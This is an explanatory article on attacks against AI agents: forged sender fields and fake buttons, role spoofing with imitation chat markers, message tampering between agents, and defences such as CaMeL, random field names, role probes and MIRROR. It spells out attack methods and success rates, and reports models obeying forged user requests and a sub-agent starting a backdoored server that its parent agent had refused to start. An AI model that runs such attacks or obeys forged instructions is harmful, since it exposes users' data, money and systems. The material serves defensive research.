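On Slack, an ordinary workspace member posted a message containing a fake one from the channel's administrator, with sensitive content. Claude Code, asked to summarise the channel, attributed that content to the administrator. Neither experiment went on to have the agent act harmfully because of the false name. The harm would depend on what the user or agent did next. For instance, if Bob had instructions to answer Charlie's emails, a forged sender field might be enough to get the salary list.

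The Slack connection printed each message under a line with the writer's name and permanent ID. This is another problem for Shapira and colleagues' proposal to have the model check the owner's ID. An ID is hard to fake in Slack's own records, but once the harness prints it as text, anyone who knows it can type the same characters.

The attack on browsing agents uses a fake button instead of a fake sender. These agents give the model a summary of a web page in which each element has a number, and the model selects an element to click by giving its number. The attacker posts a product review that imitates a "Read More" button and reuses the number of the real "Buy Now" button. When a user asks for a summary of the reviews, the model tries to open the rest of the attacker's review, and the software clicks "Buy Now". This worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser,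 all of which numbered elements in order, so the attacker could work out the right number in advance. Claude in Chrome did show a permission dialog for a click on the site, but the dialog didn't identify the button.

### The same defences against two attacks

To compare defences, the team put GPT-5.2 in charge of simulated email, Slack, banking and travel accounts from AgentDojo, a public benchmark. It ran 108 new data injection attacks and the benchmark's 935 existing instruction injection attacks. The existing attacks almost never worked, with success rates between 0.0% and 0.7% under every defence and 0.2% with no added defence at all. Data injection was far more successful:

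| Defence | What it does | Data injection success |
|---|---|---|
| None added | Relies on the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Scans incoming text for injected instructions | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Checks whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plans the steps before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Adds an unpredictable suffix to each field name | 28.7% |
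| CaMeL, no policies | Keeps raw outside text from the model that chooses actions | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where data came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Limits tool calls with written rules | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence | 0.0% |

The gap is real but probably overstates how well the defences handle instruction injection. AgentDojo has been public since 2024, so developers have had time to train models against attacks like those in it, whereas the data injection attacks were new. Some data injection attacks also had an easier goal, because they only had to get a false value into the agent's final answer rather than make it send money or leak a file. Still, a defence that performs well on AgentDojo's existing attacks may not stop a forged sender.

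Most of the failures occur because training does not teach models to separate a comment's author from its text. Developers do train models to keep instructions apart from data, which should stop a comment from posing as the user's request, but the author and the text are both data and arrive in the same tool result.

Prompt Guard looks for phrases typical of injected instructions. It caught 326 of the 935 instruction attacks and none of the 108 data attacks, whose text looked like ordinary records. AlignmentCheck tests whether the agent's actions match what the user wanted, and in data attacks they usually do. It allowed 94 of the 108 data attacks and referred 14 to a human, but identified the injected data as the cause in only one of those 14. The reasons it gave for the other 13 could have misled the person reviewing them.

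IsolateGPT fixes a plan before the agent reads anything from outside, so a stranger cannot add a step. But if the plan is to find and apply the maintainer's fix, a forged author name changes what the agent applies without changing the plan. In CaMeL's basic design, a quarantined model reads the outside text and can only return values. A second model decides what to do with those values and never sees the raw text, so a stranger's instructions don't reach it. If the quarantined model misreads the sender, though, it returns the wrong name, and the second model acts on it.

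Progent can stop an attack without detecting the forgery. For example, a rule that allows payments only to known accounts blocks a payment to an unknown account even if the agent accepts the forged sender name. Progent blocked every attack in which a rule covered the value that the attacker had changed. But writing such rules for every tool is laborious, and more than a fifth of the attacks changed a value that no rule covered.

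Only CaMeL's strict version, which labels data by origin and carries the labels through the agent's work, gave complete protection. It was also by far the most restrictive. With no attack under way, the agent completed 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without the defence. The normal version would probably have done better than 23.1% if a bug had not dropped the labels when the quarantined model extracted a value.

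### Random identifiers and sanitising

Software can make a sender field harder to forge by adding a new random suffix to its label each time, so that "name" becomes something like "name_f7x9k2", and telling the model to trust only fields with that suffix. An attacker who writes an imitation in advance doesn't know the suffix, so the imitation will have the wrong label. The suffix works much like a nonce in a login protocol. A suffix of six lowercase letters or digits has 36⁶ possible values, about 2.2 billion.

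In the test of models without tools, this reduced the attack's success rate on JSON from between 31.3% and 43.3% to at most 3.0%. The rate stayed that low even when the attacker knew the correct suffix, so secrecy cannot be the only reason the method worked. Perhaps the unusual field names or the extra instruction made the models read the records more carefully. Secrecy mattered a great deal on web pages. Random element IDs cut the success rate to zero when the attacker did not know the ID, but the rate was between 60% and 100% when the attacker did. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, already used random IDs, and the button attack failed there.

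The method did less well in the simulated accounts, where 28.7% of attacks still succeeded. Most of the successful attacks added an entry to a list that the agent used as a whole. If the agent has to add up all transactions, for example, a fake one changes the total even if its fields have the wrong suffix. The method also can't protect plain text, which has no fields or elements to attach random names to. GitHub's command-line program returns comments as plain text unless the caller asks for JSON, so this defence would not protect an agent that uses the default. Random field names had little effect on ordinary tasks. Agents completed 83.3% of them, only slightly fewer than without the defence.

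Sanitising means removing dangerous characters from untrusted text before the model reads it. Ordinary software can do this precisely because only a few characters have special meaning to a parser. A model may accept a curly quotation mark or a dollar sign as a boundary, so the team's sanitiser had to strip a wide range of characters. This cut the attack success rate to 3.0% or less on JSON and to 0–26.7% on web pages, but it also damaged file paths, web links and other legitimate text that the agent needed. Without an attack, the models' accuracy fell from 81–85% to 68–72% on JSON questions and from at least 97.8% to 67–81% on web pages.

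### What the attacker has to know

The attacker needs a place where outsiders can write text that the agent will read, such as an issue thread, an inbox or a shop's reviews. The attacker also has to know roughly how the agent's data is laid out. This is easy to find out when the user's own computer assembles the data, as in the GitHub comment case, because the attacker can run the same agent and look at its output, read its source code if that is public, or reverse-engineer the program.

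Formats that exist only on a company's servers are harder to learn, such as ChatGPT's and Claude's email records and the markers around tool calls that the pull request attack imitated. The team got the models to reveal these formats through jailbreaks, conversations that lead a model to break its own rules. Choi told The Hacker News that this worked on GPT, Claude and Gemini, with varying effort. Choi added that a company's smaller models are easier to jailbreak and tend to share a format with its larger ones. Choi expects this to remain possible because models do not reliably keep such formats secret. A company could change its format often, but the results with wrong quotation marks suggest that an outdated imitation might still work.

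When The Hacker News covered the attack in July, nobody had publicly reported its use outside research. The census by Nakibly and Babo, published in November, covered 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments and found 43 attacks on other people's agents in hidden text. Eight tried to forge an agent's verdict. One, in a Microsoft project, posed as an internal note saying that someone had already reviewed the issue and that the agent should let it pass. None of the 43 was in a comment, where the maintainer attack would appear. But the census covered only hidden text, so it would have missed visible forgeries. Its comments also came from an archive that by August 2026 held only about 2% of the volume of new issues.

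Nakibly and Babo also found 47 hidden markers in ten projects. The markers record, for each project's own agents, an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment could type the same marker. The researchers saw no attacker do this, and they did not examine whether the software that reads the markers checks who wrote them.

### Vendors' responses and GitHub's filters

The team reported its findings to the companies before publication. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic confirmed that the attack is valid, according to The Hacker News, while Nanobrowser had not replied by the time of the paper. Choi said the team had "not been informed of any fix, whether shipped or planned." No later announcement of a fix from the three companies has been found.

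The measures that best match the maintainer case come from GitHub, and at least one is older than the paper. In December 2025, GitHub (2025) described a "lockdown mode" for its Model Context Protocol server. For public projects, the server checks each author's recorded account and withholds comments from anyone without push access, the right to change the project's code. GitHub lists the impersonation of maintainers among the threats this addresses. Lockdown mode would drop the stranger's comment at step 4, so the model would never see it. But an operator has to turn the mode on, and it only affects content fetched through the server. In the team's demonstration, Claude Code fetched the thread with the command-line program, so lockdown mode would not have helped.

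A related feature, integrity filtering, covers agents that run automatically within a project through GitHub's agentic workflows. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that the trust level of content depends on its author and on whether a maintainer has endorsed it. On public projects, the default filter admits content from owners, members and collaborators and removes comments by strangers, according to GitHub. Private projects have no such filter by default. Choi's team tested neither feature.

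Filtering by author can block text that an agent needs. An agent that sorts bug reports from the public, for example, has to read what the public writes. In its guidance, GitHub accepts turning lockdown mode off for that job and for detecting spam. With integrity filtering, a maintainer can instead attach a label that lets a particular item through. The model then reads the whole item, including any text imitating another author that the maintainer missed.

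GitHub's server has also had code since May 2026 for labelling tool results as trusted or untrusted, according to the software package directory pkg.go.dev (2026), but a separate service has to enforce the labels. Docker's *CVE 2026 48529* describes a flaw in lockdown mode's author check on servers with several users. The software stored the first user's identity and view of a project's permissions, then reused them for everyone who connected later, so it could classify an outsider's text as safe.

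## Tool output that the model takes for its user

A forged sender field misleads the model about who sent a message, but the model still treats the text as data. Alice can gain more by imitating Bob's owner. If Bob's model mistakes her email for a new request from the owner, she can ask for the salary list without using Charlie's name. Researchers call this role spoofing. The email reaches the model under the tool role, as the result of a mailbox search, and the forgery works if the model acts on part of it as though it had arrived under the user role.

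### How special tokens mark roles

The markers in a chat template are usually special tokens, vocabulary entries that the software reserves for this purpose. The role's name follows the opening marker as an ordinary word. Alice can type a marker's characters into her email, but the tokenizer, which converts text into tokens, should split them into ordinary word fragments. Her imitation then looks identical to the real marker in a log but reaches the model as different tokens.

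The model can therefore identify roles reliably by going back to the last special token that opened a message and reading the role after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) presents a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, that follows this rule with only two layers, and proves that imitation markers cannot make it identify the wrong role. Large models have many more layers, so they could easily follow the same rule.

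The rule fails if the tokenizer lets Alice produce a real special token. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that vLLM, a common program for running open models, converts marker text inside a tool result into the real token. An option in Hugging Face's software splits the markers instead, but only those that a model's configuration declares special. The configurations of 255 of the 400 most downloaded chat models leave out markers for tool calls or tool results.

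Zhan and colleagues sent models the same forged system message with real special tokens and with split ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack succeeded in 98.2% of cases with real tokens and 39.7% with split ones. On Qwen3-8B, the success rate fell only from 84.8% to 75.3%, so the attack there relied mostly on the visible text. An attacker who adapted by replacing each special token with an ordinary token that the model represents similarly brought the success rate on Llama back up to 92.2%. These results cover open models that operators run themselves, not hosted services that accept only text.

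### Training models to rank instructions by role

Markers protect Bob only if his model gives less authority to tool output than to its user. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) argued that models often gave a developer's instructions the same priority as text from strangers. It proposed ranking system messages first, then user messages, then the model's own outputs, and tool outputs last. Under this ranking, a model should follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits the higher-ranked ones, and ignore or refuse one that conflicts with them.

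Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels of authority, and trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had not seen the lower-ranked text. They treated every instruction in a web page or other tool output as conflicting. Robustness improved by up to 63% on their main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack that they had left out of the training data. They still expected powerful attacks to succeed.

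Later researchers extended the instruction hierarchy, for example to five levels in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). But models repeatedly break the ranking in benchmarks. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open models conflicting instructions and varied only how each instruction arrived. In tasks about which tool to call or where to write a file, every model followed a policy less often when it was in the real system message than when it was at the start of a user message under a written label. The gap ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. Models evidently give the role marker less weight than the hierarchy requires, though the experiment doesn't show that a written label in an email would work.

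Role spoofing can succeed even against a model that follows the hierarchy perfectly. The hierarchy ranks the user's instructions above the contents of an email, so a model that mistakes Alice's text for the user's should obey it.

### Style outweighs tags

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) set out to measure which role a model internally assigns to a piece of text. They wrapped each of a set of ordinary web passages in the markers for every role in turn. Then they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes as input the numbers a model computes internally for each token, to identify which role's markers surrounded the text. Since the passages were the same for every role, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. The probe gives each token a probability for every role, and Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user role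 "Userness".

The researchers first tried the probe on a short conversation about growing tomatoes, using gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Like many recent models, it writes out its reasoning under a separate role before it answers. With the correct markers in place, the probe assigned the reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% with all the markers removed and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user markers. The probe had learned only from markers but was responding to style, which suggests that the model represents "marked as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in much the same way.

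In the test closest to Alice's email, Ye and colleagues gave four open models real users' messages under the tool role. Userness stayed between 76% and 88% when it should have fallen to nearly zero, and the probability of the tool role never exceeded 20%.

The researchers also checked whether this confusion predicts what an agent does. In each of 1,000 trials, a web page contained a command for an agent running on gpt-oss-20b to upload a file of secrets. The command was always the same, but its framing came from a list of 212. Some framings imitated chat markers, and others simply stated that the text was from the user. The agent complied 2% of the time when the command's Userness was in the lowest range and 70% of the time when it was in the highest. Framings that named the user as the source made up 24% of the list but all of the top 5% for Userness. Userness was still linked to success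 after the researchers controlled for which role the framing named.

The 70% figure probably overstates the danger to stronger models. In an earlier test, gpt-oss-20b complied with 26% of plain injections, while the other models complied with 0% to 2%. The probes also need access to a model's internals, so Ye and colleagues could use them only on open models.

### Forged conversations against current models

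*ChatInject* (2025) showed that wrapping an injection in a model's chat template makes it more effective. Zhan and colleagues cite an increase in success rate from 5.18% to 32.05% on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated accounts. Edelman and colleagues later used a fuller forgery against newer models. Inside a tool result, they placed a fake model reply to that result, followed by a fake user request. The tokenizer split the imitation markers into ordinary text.

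A model may refuse a request because it is harmful, even if it believes the request came from the user. For example, one AgentDojo task is to send someone a security code from the user's email and delete the evidence. To distinguish such refusals from failed impersonation, Edelman and colleagues ran each attacker's task in two ways. In the control condition, the real user asked for the attacker's task after the model had finished an ordinary task. In the injection condition, the user asked only for the ordinary task, and the forged conversation contained the attacker's task. They tested each model on more than a hundred random pairs of tasks from the benchmark's office setting.

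| Model | Injection | Control | Injection as a share of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.7% | 28.6% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2% | 46.9% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.8% | 49.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.7% | 66.6% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.2% | 65.5% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.0% | 34.8% | 63.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro, for example, carried out 66.6% of the attacker's tasks when its real user asked for them and 61.7% when the forged user did. The ratio of the second figure to the first is 92.6%, so the forged user was almost as effective as the real one. This ratio doesn't penalize the attack for tasks that the model refused or failed when its real user asked.

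The last column measures the impersonation, while the injection column shows how often the attack does damage, with rates from 22% to 62%. Each ratio in the last column compares only two averages, so a model with a high ratio may still have done different tasks in the two conditions. The ratio above 100% for Claude Opus 5 is within the margin of error, and Edelman and colleagues doubt that the model prefers forged requests.

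These figures assume that the attacker can put any text into the tool result and that the software does not escape it. AgentDojo normally returns results in YAML, a structured text format, and escapes special characters, so the figures are not comparable with the benchmark's usual ones. Edelman and colleagues repeated the test under stricter conditions with two of the models. With YAML, the injection rate for GPT-5.4 was still 86.6% of the control rate, but the attack did not work on Claude Opus 5. With JSON, and with quotation marks and line breaks escaped, the ratio was 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5. Escaping therefore helps somewhat, but an attack that fails in one format may work in another. Choi's team likewise found that escaping quotation marks did not stop forged records.

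A second, simpler test avoided suspicious requests by drawing the attacker's task from the same pool as the user's. It had 24 tasks in five settings, such as email and bank accounts. For example, the user might ask the model to read the latest email and add a meeting to the calendar, while the attacker wanted it to forward the email. The attack succeeded every time on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, 98.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5 and 98.5% on Gemini 3.5 Flash. It succeeded less often only on Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 72.5%. Yet on AgentDojo, Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the forged user almost as often as the real one, so its resistance depends on the setting.

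*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much less success with forged chat markers. The researchers put a fake user message in a project's README file and tried to get six coding agents to pursue 13 harmful goals. The forgery achieved three of the goals with Gemini CLI and none with the other five agents, which included Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5. The models often recognised the fake markup as an attack. The goals were more openly malicious than most of those in the simpler test, and the forgery was probably less complete, since Edelman and colleagues also imitated the model's replies and tool calls. The success of a forged user message therefore seems to depend a good deal on the attacker's skill in building it.

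### Misleading content and fake structure

A forged user message can fool a model through content that sounds like a user's or structure that looks like the start of a new message. To find out which matters more, Edelman and colleagues designed a test called "Who Said What". They gave a model a finished conversation, quoted a few words from it, and asked whether the message containing them was a tool result.

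To test misleading content, the researchers merged several consecutive messages from a real conversation into one and asked about a passage from the middle. The only real speaker markers were those around the merged message, but the passage still sounded like its original speaker. To test fake structure, they filled every message with random web text, so that the content gave no clue to the speaker, and inserted imitation markers. They tried several marker styles on each model and kept the most effective one.

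Fake structure fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content almost never did. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with fake structure. The results depend on how the question is worded, so they are weak evidence of how any one model behaves. They do help explain why the full attack, which uses both kinds of false cue, works on so many models.

### Why training against one forgery leaves the other

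Companies already train models against injections, so Edelman and colleagues built a toy model to see what such training might do. In the model's artificial conversations, users and tools drew their "words" at random from different distributions. The correct reply depended on who had spoken last, so the model had to keep track of roles.

Training had three stages, which roughly follow how companies train real models:

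1. The model first learned from text in which 90% of conversations had no markers at all. The rest had markers made of ordinary tokens.
2. It then learned from conversations with real special tokens.
3. Finally, it saw messages in which a tool used a user's words, or the reverse, and learned to reply according to the true role.

After the second stage, user-like wording in a tool message fooled the model, but fake structural markers did not. After the third stage, the model resisted misleading content, but fake markers fooled it, and an attack that combined the two still worked. Its attention patterns, which show the tokens it draws on for a prediction, had shifted from nearby words to role names that follow something resembling a marker.

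The training data explains the change. Neither of the last two stages contained an imitation marker, so a model would give the same answers on all of that data whether it accepted every marker or only real ones. Training therefore did not favour the safe rule of accepting only real markers.

Edelman and colleagues then fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.5-27B on the "Who Said What" task. They trained one copy against misleading content and another against fake structure, and tested both on forgeries kept out of training. The table shows how often each version named the right role.

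| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading content | Trained against fake structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forgery | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitation of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Other imitation markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each copy learned to resist the kind of forgery it was trained on, including new examples, but gained little or no resistance to the other kind. The experiment did not include a copy trained on both, which might have passed every test in the table. Edelman and colleagues accept that companies may stop this attack by adding such examples to their training data, but they consider that solution brittle because the model may again learn a rule that fails on another unfamiliar kind of forgery. The test measured only whether Qwen could name the source of a passage, not whether an agent running on it would obey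 an injection.

### Comparing the believed role with the true one

The software that runs a model labels each message with a role. If it could also measure which role the model assigns internally, it could raise an alarm whenever the two differ.

Edelman and colleagues first tried to detect injections by quoting part of an earlier message and having the user ask the model, "Did I send this to you?" Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B misattributed part of every injected message and no clean ones, so their answers revealed the attack. But when the injected text included an instruction to attribute everything to a tool, the method caught none of the injections on Gemma and 25% on Qwen. Each check also requires extra computation.

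They then trained linear probes like those of Ye and colleagues, but on whole fake conversations instead of single messages. The messages in these conversations were random tokens, so the probes could not learn what a user or an attack sounds like. If any token in a tool result scores as something other than tool output, the software flags the result. It uses the highest token score rather than the average so that an attacker cannot hide a forgery in a long, harmless text.

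The probes flagged every injection in the same test, with or without the extra instruction. In a broader test, they caught more than 99% of attacks and raised no false alarms in about 2,150 clean runs. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.14%, or 14 false alarms a day for an agent that reads 10,000 tool results a day. The broader test left out injections that never fooled the model in eight tries, which is reasonable for a detector of successful spoofing. Neither test included an attacker who adjusts a forgery to evade the probes.

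Anthropic already runs probes on tool outputs in many of its products, according to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026). Those probes look for injections in general, whereas a role probe detects only role spoofing, as Edelman and colleagues acknowledge. A role probe should therefore miss a comment forged in a maintainer's name, which the model correctly treats as tool output but attributes to the wrong author. It should also miss an email in which Alice asks for the salaries in her own name, even when Bob's model complies.

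### Another agent's report as tool output

Agents often call other agents the same way they call tools. In *AOrchestra* (2026), a system that creates sub-agents for parts of a task, each sub-agent returns a summary that the main agent receives as an observation. In *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, the main agent starts its sub-agents through an "Agent tool". If Bob delegates work to Charlie in such a system, Charlie's report enters Bob's context as tool output.

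Neither Ye and colleagues nor Edelman and colleagues tested reports from agents, so the effects described here are inferred. If Charlie reads a web page containing a forged user message and copies the passage into the report, Bob's model receives it under the same role as in the experiments, and the forgery may work there too. If Charlie summarises the page, the imitation markers will probably disappear, which may weaken the forgery. When Ye and colleagues had a model rewrite forged reasoning in plainer language while keeping the same argument, its success rate fell from 61% to 10%. But a summary might still state that the user wants the salary list, and plain statements of that kind raised Userness in their agent experiment.

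Bob's model could also mistake an honest report from Charlie for its own writing. Ye and colleagues also put model-written text under the tool role, and their probe still gave it a probability of 85% to 98% of being the model's own answer. Charlie's report is this kind of text, especially if both agents run on the same model. Bob's model may therefore check Charlie's conclusions less carefully than it would check a web page.

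When a main agent delegates a task to a sub-agent, the message can carry the wrong role. He et al. found that coding agents' harnesses deliver the task to the sub-agent as a user message, even if the main agent copied it from a stranger's file. Codex, running GPT-5.5, refused to start a server with an obvious backdoor when it read the instruction in a file. When the main agent passed the same request to a sub-agent, the sub-agent started the server. A role probe would probably not detect this, because the sub-agent's model attributes the text to the user, which matches the role the harness recorded.

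## Altering messages on their way between agents

Alice can also attack by altering a message that someone else sent. Suppose Charlie asks Bob for the payroll total, and Alice changes the message in transit to request every individual salary. The message did come from Charlie, so a check on the sender passes unless it also ties the sender to the exact words. According to Hossain and colleagues, messages between agents typically lack the cryptographic authentication that would tie the two together.

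### The Agent-in-the-Middle attack

He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, named this kind of attack Agent-in-the-Middle. The attacker controls none of the agents and can only intercept and manipulate the messages that one of them, the victim, receives. The attacker knows the task but not how the agents are connected or which models they use. The attack goes like this:

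1. The attacker's own model intercepts the messages addressed to the victim.
2. It assesses how far its earlier instructions have moved the system towards the attacker's goal.
3. It writes a new instruction that suits the victim's job, for example that the question is risky and the victim should not help.
4. The victim reads the instruction and sends its reply to the other agents as usual.

He et al. call step 2 a reflection mechanism, which is unrelated to reflection attacks on login protocols. Step 3 is a prompt injection delivered inside a trusted message, so the attacker still has to persuade the victim. In one set-up, the attack succeeded 40.7% of the time with the most persuasive prompt and 19.5% with the least persuasive.

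The team used two frameworks for building multi-agent systems, AutoGen and CAMEL, and connected the agents in four ways. In a chain, each of three agents passes its work to the next. In a tree, two pairs of agents each hold a discussion and report to a parent. In a complete structure, all three agents talk to each other. In a random structure, the connections among four agents change with every task. GPT-4o ran all the agents, including the attacker's, except in a comparison of three GPT versions.

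The attacker tried either to make the system refuse to help, which succeeded in 63.8% to 99.3% of cases, or to make it do something specific. On multiple-choice questions in biology and physics, the attacker tried to shift the system's answer four letters along, from A to E for example, and succeeded in 40.7% to 93.1% of cases. On programming problems, the attacker tried to make the system add a function called `safety_check` that scans the names of the user's files, and succeeded in 73.1% to 98.5% of cases. He et al. suggest that other agents accept the extra function more easily because the program still works as intended.

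The attack's effect depended heavily on the victim's place in the speaking order. When three AutoGen agents discussed biology questions, attacking the second speaker changed 43.9% of answers, and attacking the third changed 95.3%.

He and colleagues also attacked MetaGPT and ChatDev, two systems in which agents play the staff of a software company. On MetaGPT, which passes work down a chain without checking it, the attack succeeded at least 75.7% of the time. On ChatDev, it never worked through the agents playing the chief executive or the chief product officer, but it worked 45.4% to 69.3% of the time through the chief technology officer and the programmer. ChatDev specifies the goal and output of each phase, which leaves less room for a stray instruction until the coding phase.

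### Different results from a second team

In *MIRROR*, Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the attack from its description because the original code was not public, and ran it on Gemma 4 31B, a newer open model. The table compares the two teams' success rates at changing multiple-choice answers, using the biology results from He and colleagues.

| Structure | AutoGen, He and colleagues | AutoGen, Lun and colleagues | CAMEL, He and colleagues | CAMEL, Lun and colleagues |
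|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.1% | 20.1% | 81.7% | 89.8% |
| Tree | 40.7% | 57.9% | 48.7% | 1.4% |
| Complete | 43.9% | 83.7% | 68.2% | 26.6% |
| Random | 51.5% | 78.2% | 52.4% | 3.1% |

He et al. concluded that a chain is the easiest structure to attack because a change to one agent's input affects every agent after it. In Lun et al.'s AutoGen runs, the chain was the hardest to attack. The two teams used different models, questions and attack prompts, and Lun et al. counted an attack as successful if it made the answer wrong in any way. So these results are a poor basis for choosing a structure.

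Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a much lower success rate in *SAIGuard*, where they altered messages in systems of eight GPT-4o-mini agents. With no defence, the attack succeeded 14.0% of the time, averaged over four structures. The larger number of honest agents may have weakened the effect of the altered messages.

### Small changes over several rounds

*Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents MAST, an attack designed to be less conspicuous than, for example, an instruction to refuse a biology question in a discussion about biology. The attacker controls some of the links between agents and can watch them for a long time. A trained model picks a harmful goal that suits the system's task and divides it into smaller steps. In each round, the model either chooses an agent to influence and a way to change that agent's incoming message, or leaves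 the messages unchanged.

The rewritten message must keep the original's tone and format and meet two minimum similarity scores. Both scores are computed from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and identical texts score 1. The subject, predicate and object of the two versions must have an average similarity of at least 0.80, and the full messages must score above 0.92. These scores don't measure how much a change matters. For example, "send the auditors the payroll total" and "send the auditors the payroll list" differ by one word, but only the second exposes individual salaries.

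The team trained the attacking model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, using Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs that explores branching sequences of moves. GPT-4o estimated how much damage each move would do, and the model learned to prefer the more damaging ones. Average success on three groups of tasks was between 31.9% and 36.3% without training and between 74.6% and 90.2% with the full method.

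Yan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to check whether each message fitted its sender and the task and whether it contained anything malicious. They used the results to score each attack's stealthiness, with higher scores for attacks that the model missed more often. The ranges below cover three structures and six sets of tasks.

| Attack | Success rate | Stealthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-in-the-Middle, specific behaviour | 47.6–81.8% | 29.6–48.5 |
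| Agent-in-the-Middle, refusal | 62.2–84.6% | 12.1–31.9 |
| MAST | 71.8–95.3% | 67.5–82.6 |

The comparison of success rates somewhat favours MAST, because it chooses its own goal while the older attack had to reach a fixed one, so the difference in stealthiness is more informative. When Yan and colleagues removed the limit on changes in meaning, MAST succeeded about as often as before, but its stealthiness fell from 71.0–78.6 to 49.2–53.6. The limit therefore helps to hide the changes, at least from this checker. A stronger model might catch more of them, and Yan and colleagues do not report how often the checker flagged unaltered messages.

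Agents in some systems exchange internal model representations instead of messages, which would leave a checker with no text to read. *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies agents that do this through a trained link, which avoids the computation needed to write and reread messages. Manipulating only the link made a system of safety-trained agents unsafe. Even harmless training of the link made the agents comply with harmful requests more often than when they communicated in text.

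### Why encrypted connections can fall short

TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, prevents anyone on the network from reading or changing what passes between two machines. The 2025 specification of the Agent-to-Agent Protocol (A2A) requires HTTPS in production and leaves identity information to the web connection instead of including it in the messages. If Charlie's software connects directly to Bob's, HTTPS should stop Alice from altering a message on the network.

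Often, though, the connection passes through a gateway, a service that receives requests, checks credentials, counts usage and forwards each request to the right place. API routers are the gateways between agents and the companies that run their models. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the router ends the sender's TLS session, which decrypts the request, and opens a second session to the recipient. Both connections are encrypted, but the router holds the whole text in readable form between them.

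If Alice runs such a gateway between Charlie and Bob, or breaks into it, she can change Charlie's message without breaking any encryption. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rewriting the Response Path* that a conventional man-in-the-middle would have to defeat the encryption or forge a certificate. The user gave the gateway access so that it could read and forward the traffic, but TLS cannot let a gateway read a message and also prevent it from writing a different one.

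### Sending a message by several routes

Charlie could sign the text so that Bob would notice any change, but both firms would then have to manage cryptographic keys. Lun and colleagues propose a defence called MIRROR, which avoids keys by sending each message through several gateways and having the recipient compare what arrives.

Charlie's software converts the finished message to a standard form so that every copy has the same bytes. It then computes a digest, a 32-byte fingerprint that changes completely if any part of the message changes. It uses an odd number of routes, k = 2t + 1, and sends the full message and the digest on t + 1 of them and the digest alone on the other t. Bob's software accepts a message only if more than k/2 routes deliver the same digest, and takes the text from a full copy that matches it. A route that delivers nothing in time still counts towards k.

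The digest on its own gives no protection, because Alice can alter a message and compute a new digest for it. All the protection comes from the majority. With k = 5, three routes carry full copies, two carry only digests, and Bob needs three matching digests:

| Routes Alice controls | What they deliver | Digests for the original | Digests for the altered message | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The same altered message | 3 | 2 | Bob gets the original |
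| 2 | Nothing | 3 | 0 | Bob gets the original |
| 3 | The same altered message | 2 | 3 | Bob gets the altered message |
| 3 | Nothing | 2 | 0 | Bob gets no message |

If Alice controls two routes, at least one of the three full copies is unaltered, so Bob can always recover the text. If she controls three, at least one of them carries a full copy, so she can always supply the false text. Ordinary faults reduce the number of altered routes Bob can tolerate. If Alice alters the message on two routes and one honest route fails, the original and the altered version get two digests each, and Bob receives neither.

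If all five routes run through a single provider, whoever controls that provider controls every vote. If they are split two, two and one among three providers, Alice gains at most two votes by controlling one provider, which is not enough to win, but she gains a majority by controlling any two. Lun and colleagues therefore advise that no provider, region or administrative domain should carry a majority of the routes. That can be hard to verify, because two providers may resell the same underlying service without disclosing it.

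### Results against a judge

Lun and colleagues compared MIRROR with a judge model that reads messages and blocks suspicious ones. MIRROR with five routes reduced the attack's success rate to 0% across both frameworks, the four structures and three benchmarks. The judge also brought the rate close to 0%. It blocked no harmless outputs on AutoGen, but on CAMEL it blocked 10.2% of them on multiple-choice questions, and 40.9% and 44.2% on the two programming benchmarks.

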